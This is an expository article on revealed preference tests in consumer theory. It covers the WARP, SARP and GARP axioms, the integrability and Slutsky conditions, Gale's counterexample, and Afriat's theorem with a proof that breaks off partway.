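# Revealed preference tests with complete and incomplete choice data: integrability, Afriat's theorem and their stochastic counterparts

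## What does a revealed preference test need to observe?

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer people's preferences from their choices. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938, and its main use since then has been to test an assumption behind much of the theory of consumer behaviour, that each consumer has a stable preference and buys the best they can afford. Economists can't observe preferences directly, so in a revealed preference test they examine prices and purchases for combinations that the assumption rules out. Finding one refutes the assumption for that consumer. If there are none, the assumption could still be false, but for many kinds of data a theorem guarantees that at least one preference fits all the observed choices.

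Economists have made different assumptions about what the record of a consumer's choices contains. Samuelson and Hendrik Houthakker, who extended Samuelson's work in 1950, assumed that the economist sees a consumer's entire demand function, which gives the consumer's choice at every combination of prices and income. In 1967 Sydney Afriat developed a test for a finite list of purchases, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) describe as the more realistic setting in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Observation is complete when the economist knows the choice, or its probability, in every situation the theory covers, and partial when some of the choices are missing.

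### Bundles, budgets and utility

A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good. With two goods, (2, 0) means two units of the first and none of the second. At prices p = (p₁, p₂), the bundle x = (x₁, x₂) costs p₁x₁ + p₂x₂, written p·x. The consumer's budget is the set of all bundles he or she can afford at those prices with a given income. When the record contains only prices and purchases, the amount spent takes the place of income, so a consumer who bought x at prices p could have afforded any bundle y with p·y ≤ p·x.

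A preference is a ranking of bundles by the relation "at least as good as". It must be complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of bundles, possibly as a tie. It must also be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A utility function U assigns a number to each bundle, and it represents a preference if U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling all of them gives another utility function that represents the same preference.

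Suppose now that an economist has a list of purchases, with the bundle xᵗ and the prices pᵗ for each occasion t. In the definition that Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, use for their survey of the field, a utility function rationalizes the list if, on every occasion,

pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·y implies U(xᵗ) ≥ U(y).

In words, the consumer never passed over an affordable bundle with higher utility. Similarly, a preference rationalizes the list if each purchased bundle is at least as good as every bundle the consumer could have afforded at the time. Both definitions require only that the purchases be consistent with maximization, whether or not the consumer calculated anything.

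### Revealed comparisons and the three axioms

If a consumer buys a bundle x at prices p when another bundle y would have cost no more, economists call x *revealed preferred* to y, because the consumer could have bought y instead. If y would have cost less, x is *strictly revealed preferred* to y. Prices and quantities are enough to determine both relations.

Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), a consumer who buys x when a different bundle y is affordable never buys y when x is affordable. Houthakker's strong axiom (SARP) rules out cycles of any length in which each bundle is revealed preferred to a different one that comes next, and the last to the first. The generalized axiom (GARP), Hal Varian's name for a condition of Afriat's, rules out only cycles with at least one strict comparison.

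An example with three goods shows the difference between the weak axiom (WARP) and the strong axiom (SARP). A consumer buys one unit of good 1 at prices (2, 1, 3), one unit of good 2 at (3, 2, 1) and one unit of good 3 at (1, 3, 2), spending 2 each time. At the first prices, a unit of good 2 cost 1 and a unit of good 3 cost 3, so the purchase reveals a preference for good 1 over good 2 but nothing about good 3. Similarly, the second purchase reveals a preference for good 2 over good 3, and the third for good 3 over good 1. No two purchases contradict each other, so WARP holds, but the three preferences form a cycle, so SARP and GARP fail. Such an example needs at least three goods. Dziewulski and colleagues report, from earlier work by Rose and by Banerjee and Murphy, that with two goods a data set without contradictory pairs also satisfies GARP.

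SARP and GARP treat ties differently. A consumer who at prices (1, 1) buys (2, 0) one week and (0, 2) the next violates SARP, and WARP too, because each bundle was affordable when the other was bought. GARP still holds, because both bundles cost exactly 2, so neither is strictly revealed preferred to the other. Someone who regards the two goods as perfect substitutes, with U = x₁ + x₂, might buy this way. SARP therefore fits a theory in which every budget has a single best bundle, and GARP fits one that allows several. Papers also differ on whether WARP allows ties. Dziewulski and colleagues use the name for a version that does, whereas *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) reserves it for single-valued demand and calls the version that allows ties WGARP.

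### A refutation from two purchases

Two goods and two purchases are enough to refute utility maximization. A consumer buys (2, 0) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 2) at prices (1, 2). Each purchase costs 4, but the other bundle would have cost only 2 at the same prices. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates WARP, SARP and GARP.

The contradiction also follows without the axioms if we assume that this consumer always prefers to have more of a good. At prices (2, 1), the bundle (1, 2) costs 4, which is within the budget, so the chosen bundle (2, 0) must be at least as good. But (1, 2) has one more unit of good 1 than (0, 2), and the same amount of good 2. Hence U(2, 0) ≥ U(1, 2) > U(0, 2). At prices (1, 2), the bundle (2, 1) costs 4, and the same steps give U(0, 2) ≥ U(2, 1) > U(2, 0). U(2, 0) and U(0, 2) cannot each be greater than the other. The test needs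 only the prices and chosen bundles from the two purchases, without an estimate of the consumer's tastes or a formula for the utility function.

### Why the test needs an assumption about preferences

The refutation depends on the assumption that more is better. Without it, the constant function U(x) = 0 rationalizes both purchases, because (2, 0) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 2) at prices (1, 2) each give as much utility as anything else the consumer could have bought. The same function would rationalize any other purchases. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) make this point about Afriat's theorem in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. If the consumer may be indifferent across all alternatives, consistency imposes no restrictions on the observations, and the theory is said to have no empirical content.

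Constant utility succeeds because the definition above requires only *weak rationalization*, meaning that each observed choice has to be among the best available options, though other options may be equally good. Under *strong rationalization*, the observed choices have to be exactly the set of best available options. A constant utility function makes every affordable bundle a best one, so under the strong notion it fits only a consumer who would accept anything in the budget. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) takes the two notions from a 2016 book by Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique, and notes that the weak one needs further conditions on preferences to exclude trivial explanations. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that the tradition before Afriat was to rationalize a demand function exactly.

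Strong rationalization, however, requires the economist to know every option that the consumer would have been content with, and a receipt shows only one. Economists working with purchase data therefore usually accept weak rationalization and restrict the preferences instead. The standard restriction is *local nonsatiation*, which means that every neighbourhood of every bundle, however small, contains a better bundle. This is a weaker assumption than "more is better", because it allows for goods that the consumer dislikes.

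Local nonsatiation ensures that a consumer strictly prefers the bundle they buy to any bundle that would have cost strictly less. If a consumer buys x when y would have cost strictly less, every bundle close enough to y was affordable too. By local nonsatiation, one of these bundles, z, is strictly better than y. Since the consumer chose x when z was affordable, x is at least as good as z and therefore strictly better than y. A cycle of revealed comparisons with one strict link would then make some bundle strictly better than itself, so anyone who maximizes a locally nonsatiated preference satisfies GARP.

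*The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2010) explains why a test needs some source of strict comparisons. It distinguishes failing to observe a preference from observing that a preference is absent. If a record can contain only entries of the form "x is at least as good as y", a person who is indifferent between all things fits every possible record, so even transitivity cannot be tested. A record that refutes transitivity must show that x is at least as good as y, that y is at least as good as z, and that x is *not* at least as good as z. When ties may go unseen, choices alone do not supply entries of the last kind, but prices combined with local nonsatiation do.

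The assumption is not harmless in every market. It fails when goods come only in whole units, because a bundle then has no close neighbours, and Dziewulski and colleagues show the consequence with a small example. A consumer buys one unit of good 1 at prices (3, 2) and one unit of good 2 at prices (2, 3). Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so GARP fails. Yet U = x₁ + x₂ explains both purchases: with 3 to spend, the consumer can afford one unit of either good and no more, and the two are equally good. The consumer wastes a unit of money each time because there is nothing to spend it on. Polisson and Quah showed in 2013 that GARP is again a valid requirement once the consumer can also spend money on some divisible good, even one that the economist never sees. (The refutation from (2, 0) and (0, 2) survives whole units without any such help, since (1, 2) and (2, 1) are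 themselves whole-unit bundles.)

### Three ways in which choices can be missing

The most familiar gap is the budgets that the consumer never faced. If the third purchase is removed from the example with three goods, the other two are consistent, and the record no longer shows the cycle in the consumer's behaviour. An experimenter can sometimes close this gap when people choose one alternative from a finite set, called a menu. Four alternatives make eleven menus of two or more, and a laboratory subject can go through all of them in a few minutes. But prices and incomes vary continuously, so no finite record covers every budget.

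Choice data can also be incomplete because the economist does not see every option that the person would have been equally happy to take. The shopper who bought (2, 0) at prices (1, 1) may have regarded (0, 2) as just as good, and the economist cannot find out unless the same prices return. This problem can remain even if the economist records one purchase at every conceivable budget. Richter's theorem of 1966, the basic result on strong rationalization, applies to any collection of budgets or menus, however small, provided that the economist sees all the acceptable options in each. Nishimura and colleagues handle both situations in one framework. They represent the data by the set of all choice rules that include the observed choices among the acceptable ones. If the economist sees every tie, that set contains only one rule.

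The last gap is that the data may not link one person's choices across budgets. Many surveys are repeated cross-sections, which sample different people at each budget, whereas a panel follows the same people across several budgets. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) notes that testing WARP requires repeated observations of a consumer at different prices, which a cross-section does not provide.

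Suppose everyone has 4 to spend. At prices (2, 1), half of a large sample buys (2, 0) and half buys (0, 4). At prices (1, 2), half of a new sample from the same population buys (4, 0) and half buys (0, 2). If everyone sticks to one good, the people who buy (2, 0) at the first prices buy (4, 0) at the second, and nobody violates WARP. If everyone switches goods, those who buy (2, 0) at the first prices buy (0, 2) at the second, which is the refutation worked out above, and half the population is inconsistent. Both cases produce the same frequencies, which are compatible with any share of violators from zero to one half. Econometricians call such a range of possible values an identified set.

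The phrase "partial observability" can refer to different gaps in the data. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert use it for equally good options that are missing from the record, a sense they take from *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2014). The 2010 working paper version also applied the idea to data that contain no comparison between two alternatives. Many other writers use the phrase for budgets or menus that nobody faced, and *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices* (Crawford and Polisson, 2016) uses it for missing prices.

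Choice data can also be deterministic, giving the option a person takes, or stochastic, giving the probability or frequency of each option. For stochastic choice, the counterpart of a utility function is a random utility model, which is a probability distribution over preferences, with the best option chosen under each preference drawn. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) contrasts Falmagne's 1978 characterization of this model, which needs complete data, with McFadden and Richter's, which also covers incomplete data. McFadden and Richter's condition is the Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference, and Stoye's *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) gives a one-paragraph proof of their result. For deterministic choice, the corresponding results are the integrability theorem, in Hurwicz and Uzawa's 1971 version, for complete data and Afriat's theorem for incomplete data.

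| | Complete observation | Partial observation |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic choice | Hurwicz and Uzawa's integrability theorem | Afriat's theorem |
| Stochastic choice | Falmagne's theorem | McFadden and Richter's theorem |

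## What can be tested when the whole demand function is known?

A consumer's demand function x(p, m) gives the quantities the consumer buys at prices p and income m. When economists know the whole function, they can test whether it could come from maximizing a utility function by checking its derivatives. They call this the *integrability problem* because they recover the utility function by integrating a system of differential equations. The theory assumes that the consumer spends all income, so that p·x(p, m) = m, a property called budget exhaustion or Walras' law.

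### The integrability equations

Suppose first that the consumer does maximize a utility function U. The *expenditure function* e(p, u) gives the smallest amount of money that buys a utility of at least u at prices p. Let x be the cheapest bundle that reaches u at prices p. At any other prices q the consumer could still buy x, at a cost of q·x, so e(q, u) ≤ q·x, and the two sides are equal at q = p. The gap between them is therefore smallest at q = p, where its derivatives must be zero. The derivative of q·x with respect to the price of good i is xᵢ, so the derivative of e is xᵢ as well. Since x is also what the consumer would buy with an income of e, we get

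∂e/∂pᵢ = xᵢ(p, e) for every good i.

When the price of a loaf of bread rises by a penny, someone who buys ten loaves needs about ten pence more to stay equally well off. This is an example of Shephard's lemma.

The right-hand side involves only the demand function. An economist who knows the demand function can therefore look, without using U, for a function μ of prices that solves the equations with the starting value μ(p⁰) = m⁰. If the consumer has a utility function, μ(p) is the income that makes them as well off at prices p as m⁰ does at prices p⁰.

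### Why the Slutsky matrix has to be symmetric

There is one equation for each good but only one unknown function, so the equations can contradict each other. To see when they do, differentiate the equation for good i with respect to the price of good j. That price affects xᵢ directly, and also through μ, which rises at the rate xⱼ. The result is

sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ·∂xᵢ/∂m.

These numbers form the *Slutsky matrix*. The entry sᵢⱼ is the effect of a rise in the price of good j on the demand for good i when the consumer also receives just enough extra income to still afford the old bundle. If μ exists, sᵢⱼ is its second derivative with respect to pᵢ and pⱼ. The order of differentiation does not matter, so sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ.

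The same condition means that the total compensation for a set of price rises does not depend on their order. If the price of good 2 rises by a small amount ε and then the price of good 1 rises by ε, with the consumer compensated at each step, the consumer is already buying s₁₂ε more of good 1 when its price rises, which adds s₁₂ε² to the compensation. In the opposite order, the extra term is s₂₁ε². If the two terms differ, an economist could raise the prices in one order, bring them back down by the other route, and leave the consumer at the original prices with a different income. The compensation is supposed to keep the consumer exactly as well off throughout, so this cannot happen if utility rises with income.

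If x is continuously differentiable, Frobenius's theorem implies that the differential equations have a unique local solution through every starting point exactly when the Slutsky matrix is symmetric everywhere.

### Why it has to be negative semidefinite

A solution of the equations need not be an expenditure function. An expenditure function is concave in prices, because the consumer can always keep the old bundle, whose cost changes in a straight line, and may find something cheaper. The matrix of second derivatives of a concave function is *negative semidefinite*, which for the Slutsky matrix means that

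Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ ≤ 0 for every list of price changes v.

In particular no sᵢᵢ is positive, so a compensated rise in the price of a good never increases the demand for it.

With two goods, the demand function xᵢ = pᵢm/(p₁² + p₂²) has a symmetric Slutsky matrix but fails this condition. The consumer buys more of whichever good is more expensive. The equations have the solution μ = k√(p₁² + p₂²), where k is a constant, but this function is convex. The corresponding utility function is U = x₁² + x₂², and the consumer always picks the worst bundle on the budget line. With an income of 5, they buy (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) and (1, 2) at prices (1, 2), although each time the other bundle would have cost only 4. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) uses the same two bundles to show that symmetry alone does not make choices consistent.

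### From the solution to a utility function

In a set of lecture notes, Border (2003), in *The "Integrability Problem"*, sets out how to get from μ to a utility function. Choose some reference prices p*. For each budget (p, m), start the solution there and follow it to p*. The value it reaches, which we can write as w(p, m), is the income that would be worth as much at the reference prices as m is at prices p. Then give this number to the bundle that the consumer buys from the budget:

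U(x(p, m)) = w(p, m).

Only one solution passes through each combination of prices and income, so two different solutions never cross. If one lies above another at some set of prices, it lies above it at all prices, so the ranking of bundles doesn't depend on the choice of p*.

The remaining step, showing that the consumer maximizes this U, uses negative semidefiniteness. Suppose the consumer buys x⁰ at prices p⁰, and let prices move in a straight line to p¹ while income follows μ. Border differentiates the cost of the consumer's changing bundle *at the old prices* p⁰ and shows that this cost never falls if the Slutsky matrix is negative semidefinite. Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa had proved a strict version, that any bundle other than x⁰ that the consumer buys at p¹ with at least the compensating income would have been too expensive at p⁰. So if x¹ was affordable when the consumer chose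 x⁰, the consumer must have bought x¹ with less than the compensating income, and therefore U(x¹) < U(x⁰).

Hurwicz and Uzawa's theorem of 1971 puts these steps together. Suppose that a demand function

- exhausts the budget at all positive prices and all incomes,
- is differentiable everywhere,
- has a Slutsky matrix that is symmetric and negative semidefinite everywhere, and
- has income effects ∂xᵢ/∂m that stay below some fixed number at all incomes, as long as prices stay between given positive bounds.

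Then there is a utility function U for which x(p, m) is the single best affordable bundle at every budget, which makes U a strong rationalization. U ranks only the bundles that the consumer buys at some budget, so the theorem does not determine how any bundles they never buy should be ranked.

Rationality does not require the bound on income effects. Frobenius's theorem gives a solution only near the starting prices, and Hurwicz and Uzawa used the bound to extend it to all positive prices. Hosoya (2017), in *The relationship between revealed preference and the Slutsky matrix*, removed the bound for continuously differentiable demand by using negative semidefiniteness in the existence proof too. Negative semidefiniteness makes the solution concave, so it never exceeds the cost of the original bundle at the new prices and cannot go to infinity. An individual demand function therefore comes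 from utility maximization if and only if its Slutsky matrix is symmetric and negative semidefinite at every combination of prices and income. *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry* (2025) starts from this equivalence to study populations.

Economists took 85 years to get this far. The Italian writer Giovanni Antonelli worked out the symmetry condition in 1886, for functions that give prices in terms of quantities, but his monograph stayed obscure until Herman Wold and Paul Samuelson revived it in the 1940s, according to the HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought. Eugen Slutsky proved in 1915 that utility maximization implies the condition, as *A Smooth Variant of the Afriat-Varian Theorem* recounts. Samuelson formulated the converse in his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* and suggested how to prove it. In 1950 he connected the two lines of work by showing that Antonelli's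 matrix is the inverse of a part of Slutsky's. The introduction to Hurwicz and Uzawa's paper, reprinted in Uzawa's *Preference, Production and Capital* (1989), describes the converse as the much more remarkable half of the result.

### A worked example: constant budget shares

Suppose a consumer always spends the share aᵢ of income on good i, with the shares adding up to 1. Demand is then xᵢ = aᵢm/pᵢ, which economists call Cobb-Douglas demand. For two different goods, the Slutsky formula gives

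sᵢⱼ = 0 + (aⱼm/pⱼ)(aᵢ/pᵢ) = aᵢaⱼm/(pᵢpⱼ),

which stays the same if i and j change places. The diagonal entries are sᵢᵢ = −aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)m/pᵢ². To check negative semidefiniteness, write zᵢ = vᵢ/pᵢ for the proportional price changes. The double sum then equals m times (Σaᵢzᵢ)² − Σaᵢzᵢ². This is minus the variance of the z's with the shares as weights, so it is never positive.

The equations to solve are ∂μ/∂pᵢ = aᵢμ/pᵢ. Dividing by μ turns the left-hand side into the derivative of ln μ, and integrating gives ln μ = Σaᵢ ln pᵢ + C. Expenditure is therefore a constant, which plays the part of utility, times the product of the prices raised to their shares:

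μ = u·p₁^a₁·p₂^a₂ ⋯ pₙ^aₙ.

To find U, set all reference prices to 1, so that w(p, m) is m divided by that product. Since the consumer buys the bundle x when pᵢ = aᵢm/xᵢ, substituting these prices makes m cancel out and leaves

U(x) = (x₁/a₁)^a₁·(x₂/a₂)^a₂ ⋯ (xₙ/aₙ)^aₙ.

Suppose a consumer spends half their income on each of two goods. With an income of 100 and both prices at 1, the consumer buys (50, 50). If the price of good 1 rises to 4, the formula for μ gives a compensating income of 100·√4 = 200, with which the consumer buys (25, 100). Utility is unchanged because 50 × 50 and 25 × 100 both equal 2,500.

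### Why two goods are a special case

With only two goods, symmetry holds automatically for any demand function that exhausts the budget and doesn't change when all prices and income double. Differentiating the budget equation gives p₁s₁₁ + p₂s₂₁ = 0. Because proportional changes in prices and income have no effect, p₁s₁₁ + p₂s₁₂ = 0 as well. Subtracting one equation from the other gives s₁₂ = s₂₁. Even a consumer who always picks the worst bundle could therefore pass the symmetry test.

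With n goods, the same two properties leave (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent equations for symmetry to satisfy. There is one with three goods, three with four goods, and 36 with ten. These equations must hold exactly at every price and income, whereas negative semidefiniteness consists of inequalities, which can hold strictly. Hosoya's work on consumer theories with and without utility maximization makes the difference precise for functions that give a consumer's exchange ratios between goods at each bundle. With three or more goods, the functions that satisfy symmetry form a *nowhere dense* set, which means that every neighbourhood of functions contains a smaller one with no such function in it. There is no similar result for negative semidefiniteness.

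So a test with complete observation is very demanding when there are at least three goods. Someone who chose by a smooth rule of thumb would pass only by coincidence. But an economist who measured a perfect utility maximizer's demand with a tiny error would probably also find that symmetry fails. The theorem applies only to exact demand functions, and it gives no measure of how far from rational a consumer with a slightly asymmetric Slutsky matrix is.

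### What the axioms require of a demand function

The revealed preference axioms also apply to a demand function, which gives the choice from every budget. Since x(p, m) is a single bundle, SARP is the natural axiom. Houthakker argued in 1950 that SARP characterizes utility maximization, though he implicitly assumed a differentiable utility function. Uzawa proved in 1959 that SARP is sufficient for a continuous preference under some conditions on demand, including limits on how fast it responds to income. Marcel Richter proved in 1966 that a demand function, continuous or not, comes from a complete and transitive preference if and only if it satisfies SARP.

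Richter's theorem is easy to prove. If a demand function satisfies SARP, the chains of revealed comparisons form a transitive ranking with no cycles, which may leave some pairs of bundles unranked. By Szpilrajn's theorem, any such ranking can be extended to cover every pair. The bundle the consumer buys then ranks above everything else in the budget. Conversely, if demand comes from such a complete ranking, it must satisfy SARP, because a cycle would rank a bundle above itself.

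WARP, which looks only at pairs of purchases, corresponds to negative semidefiniteness. Border (2016), in *WARP and the Slutsky matrix*, gives a short proof based on an argument of Samuelson's. A consumer buys x⁰ at prices p⁰. Prices change to p¹, and the consumer receives exactly the income that still buys x⁰, but chooses a different bundle x¹. The two bundles cost the same at p¹, so x¹ is revealed preferred to x⁰. By WARP, x¹ must have been unaffordable before, so p⁰·x¹ > p⁰·x⁰. Subtracting this inequality from the equality at p¹ gives

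(p¹ − p⁰)·(x¹ − x⁰) < 0.

When income is adjusted to compensate for a price change, the inner product of the price change and the change in demand is at most zero. For a small price change tv, the compensated change in demand is approximately tSv, where S is the Slutsky matrix. Dividing the inner product by t² and letting t go to zero gives v·Sv ≤ 0 for every v, so S is negative semidefinite.

*The Demand Theory of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Mas-Colell, Sonnenschein and Kihlstrom, 1976) proves that WARP implies negative semidefiniteness but does not follow from it. Negative *definiteness*, under which the double sum is strictly negative for all price changes not proportional to the prices themselves, is sufficient for WARP but not necessary. SARP is equivalent to negative semidefiniteness together with symmetry. The difference between WARP and SARP on a smooth demand function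 is therefore essentially symmetry, which fits Rose's finding that WARP implies SARP when there are only two goods.

### Gale's consumer

In the 1950s some economists still believed that WARP was enough for utility maximization with any number of goods. David Gale disproved this in 1960 with a demand function for three goods:

x₁ = (4p₂ − 3p₁)m/D, x₂ = (4p₃ − 3p₂)m/D, x₃ = (4p₁ − 3p₃)m/D.

Here D is the number that makes the bundle cost exactly m. The formulas apply as long as none of the three quantities is negative. At other prices, Gale lowers some of the prices until the formulas give no negative quantities, then uses the formulas at the lower prices.

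*On Gale's Contribution in Revealed Preference Theory* (Hosoya, 2022) works through Gale's example in detail. Gale's demand function satisfies WARP. At prices (1, 1, 1) and an income of 3, the consumer buys one unit of each good, and the Slutsky entries are s₁₂ = 11/3 and s₂₁ = −1/3. The consumer therefore buys more of good 1 after a compensated rise in the price of good 2, but less of good 2 after a compensated rise in the price of good 1. If both prices go up by 0.1, one after the other, the total compensation is about 0.04 higher when the price of good 2 rises first than when the price of good 1 does. A continuous demand function that comes from a preference must have a symmetric Slutsky matrix wherever it is continuously differentiable. Since s₁₂ and s₂₁ differ, no preference generates Gale's function.

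Gale also found an explicit cycle. Its first four purchases are as follows.

| Prices | Income | Bundle | Cost of the next bundle at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 16, 12) | 9 | (1, 0, 0) | 9 |
| (340, 440, 330) | 303 | (0.6, 0, 0.3) | 300 |
| (410, 400, 300) | 303 | (0.3, 0, 0.6) | 300 |
| (16, 12, 9) | 9 | (0, 0, 1) | 9 |

Each bundle is revealed preferred to the next, so one unit of good 1 is indirectly revealed preferred to one unit of good 3. The demand function is symmetric under rotation of the three goods, so similar steps lead from good 3 to good 2 and from good 2 back to good 1. The whole cycle contains nine purchases.

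Gale's main argument had a gap. He showed that his function violates Antonelli's condition, which rules out a differentiable utility function but, as Hosoya points out, not every preference. The cycle rules out every preference, so Hosoya concludes that Gale deserves credit for the discovery despite the gap.

Searching for cycles up to a fixed length cannot replace the symmetry condition, because the shortest cycle in a demand function can be arbitrarily long, as Wayne Shafer showed in 1977. A test that looked only for cycles of up to twenty purchases, for example, would miss some irrational consumers. Checking the Slutsky matrix for symmetry detects them from how demand behaves around a single budget. Peters and Wakker (1996), in *Cycle-preserving extension of demand functions to new commodities*, developed a way to add goods to a demand function without changing the length of its shortest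 cycle.

Samuelson called a consumer like Gale's easily cheated. Such a consumer could willingly swap x for y, y for z, and z for a smaller bundle with the same proportions as x. Each swap looks fair to them, but after all three they have less of every good. This cannot happen with two goods, because the consumer's indifference curves fit together without any further condition.

### Demand functions with kinks

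Hurwicz and Uzawa assumed that demand is differentiable, but ordinary consumers can violate this assumption. For example, a consumer with utility U = √x₁ + x₂ who faces a price of 1 for each good spends the first 0.25 of income on good 1 and everything beyond that on good 2. At an income of 0.25, the share of additional income spent on good 1 drops from one to zero, so demand is not differentiable there.

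Hosoya (2024), in *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory*, replaces differentiability with the assumption that demand is *locally Lipschitz*. Within any bounded range of prices and incomes that stays away from zero, demand then changes by at most some fixed multiple of the change in prices and income, so it can have kinks but not jumps. By Rademacher's theorem, such a function is differentiable *almost everywhere*, meaning everywhere except on a set with no volume, so the Slutsky matrix exists at almost all budgets. If the demand function also exhausts the budget, it comes from a preference if and only if this matrix is symmetric and negative semidefinite at almost all budgets. Equivalently, the integrability equations have a unique concave solution from every starting point.

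The method for calculating utility also carries over. In Hosoya's treatment of the example with the kink, the recovered utility at reference prices (1, 1) is √x₁ + x₂ − 1/4 when √x₁ + x₂ is at least 1/2, and (√x₁ + x₂)² when it is smaller. Both formulas equal 1/4 when √x₁ + x₂ = 1/2, and both increase with √x₁ + x₂, so the recovered utility ranks bundles exactly as the original function does.

A continuous demand function does not always determine the consumer's preference, even when the whole function is known. In 1977 Andreu Mas-Colell found one that fits two different continuous preferences. If demand is locally Lipschitz and meets two further conditions, it fits only one preference among those that satisfy a mild continuity requirement. The conditions are that the consumer buys every bundle with positive amounts of all goods at some budget, and that the set of all bundles they ever buy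 is open relative to the set of possible bundles.

### When a small error in demand means a small error in utility

Economists have to estimate demand functions, so it matters whether a good estimate of demand leads to a good estimate of utility. Hosoya's earlier result (2017) required the derivatives of the estimated function to converge along with its values, which few estimation methods guarantee. The non-smooth theory requires only the values to converge, uniformly on every bounded range of prices and incomes away from zero. If the estimates are locally Lipschitz demand functions that come from preferences and exhaust the budget, and their limit is locally Lipschitz, then the limit also comes from a preference. The proof depends on the concave solutions because the other conditions can fail in the limit. The strict inequality in SARP may become an equality, and the derivatives in the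 Slutsky matrix may not converge.

Convergence of the recovered utility requires two further conditions. Every demand function, including the limit, must have every strictly positive bundle in its range. Each must also satisfy what Hosoya calls the C axiom, which requires the set of prices at which the consumer buys a given bundle to be closed and convex, and not to change abruptly from one bundle to the next. The estimated utility functions then converge to the true one, uniformly on any closed and bounded set of strictly positive bundles.

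Two of Hosoya's examples show what can go wrong otherwise. In the first, each consumer in a sequence regards two goods as less substitutable than the one before, and each consumer buys every positive bundle at some prices. The consumer in the limit always buys m/(p₁ + p₂) of each good, so demand gives no direct information about bundles with unequal amounts. In the second, demand converges, and the recovered utility converges to the utility for the limiting demand at all positive bundles but not at (1, 0), where it is 1/2 throughout the sequence and 1/√2, or about 0.71, for the limiting demand.

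If all the demand functions share the same Lipschitz bounds and, for any given range of bundles, the same positive lower bound on the prices at which consumers buy them, then utility converges when demand converges separately at each budget. An economist with a consistent estimator of demand, one that approaches the truth as data accumulate, then also has a consistent estimator of utility. These results hold only in the limit and don't give the size of the error in utility for a given error in demand. They also apply only to estimates that satisfy the Slutsky conditions, which an unrestricted estimate with three or more goods almost never does. The economist therefore has to impose the conditions during estimation, which assumes the rationality that the test was supposed to check.

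## What can be tested from a finite list of purchases?

An economist who has only a list of purchases can test it directly, without first estimating a demand function. Afriat showed this in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a 1964 discussion paper published in a journal in 1967. The list gives the prices pᵗ and the bundle xᵗ bought on each occasion t. All prices are positive, and the consumer can buy any nonnegative quantity of each good. The economist assumes nothing about what the consumer would have bought at other prices.

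### Afriat's theorem

For any finite list of purchases, the following four conditions are equivalent.

1. Some locally nonsatiated preference rationalizes the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There is a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

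Economists call the system in condition 3 the *Afriat inequalities*. The prices and bundles are known, so the inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers u and λ. Each uₜ is the utility of the bundle xᵗ, and each λₜ is the marginal utility of money on occasion t, the extra utility that one more unit of money would have added. If xˢ would have cost 3 more than xᵗ at the prices pᵗ, and λₜ is 0.5, then the utility of xˢ can be at most 1.5 higher than that of xᵗ. Otherwise the consumer would have gained by moving part of the way towards xˢ.

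Demuynck and Hjertstrand derive the inequalities from the textbook conditions for a maximum. A concave, differentiable function U never rises above its tangent, so U(xˢ) − U(xᵗ) ≤ ∇U(xᵗ)·(xˢ − xᵗ), where ∇U is the list of marginal utilities. If a consumer buys some of every good, then ∇U(xᵗ) = λₜpᵗ at the maximum. Substituting λₜpᵗ for ∇U(xᵗ) gives the Afriat inequalities.

Conditions 1 and 4 are equivalent, even though condition 4 looks much more demanding. Any finite list of purchases at ordinary prices that refutes concavity therefore also refutes maximization.

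### From the inequalities to a utility function

Condition 4 implies condition 1, because a strictly increasing utility function is locally nonsatiated. Condition 1 implies condition 2, because local nonsatiation rules out cycles with a strict link.

Going from condition 3 to condition 4 takes an explicit formula. Each purchase t provides a linear function of the bundle x that puts an upper limit on its utility, and U(x) is the lowest of these limits:

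U(x) = minₜ { uₜ + λₜ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) }.

Each limit increases with every quantity because λₜ and the prices are positive, so U does too. U is also continuous and concave because it is the minimum of finitely many linear functions. At a purchased bundle xˢ, the limit from purchase s is exactly uₛ, and by the Afriat inequalities none of the others is lower, so U(xˢ) = uₛ. If the consumer could have afforded a bundle y on occasion t, then pᵗ·(y − xᵗ) ≤ 0, so the limit from purchase t is at most uₜ at y. Hence U(y) ≤ uₜ = U(xᵗ), and U rationalizes the purchases.

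### From GARP to the inequalities

The difficult step is proving that condition 2 implies condition 3. Dziewulski and colleagues construct the numbers one level at a time, starting with the best bundles. One bundle ranks above another if a chain of revealed comparisons leads from the first to the second and no chain leads back. Purchases with nothing ranked above them are on level 0. The level of any other purchase is the number of bundles in the longest ranked sequence above it.

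Purchases on level 0 get u = 0 and λ = 1. At each later level, all purchases share the same u, the highest number no greater than 0 that satisfies the limits set by purchases on earlier levels. Each purchase then gets its own λ, the smallest number no less than 1 that makes its limit at each bundle on an earlier level at least as high as that bundle's u. Such a λ always exists because a larger λ raises the limit as far as necessary at any bundle that cost strictly more than the purchased one. Every bundle on an earlier level did cost strictly more, since otherwise the purchase would have revealed a preference for the purchased bundle over it.

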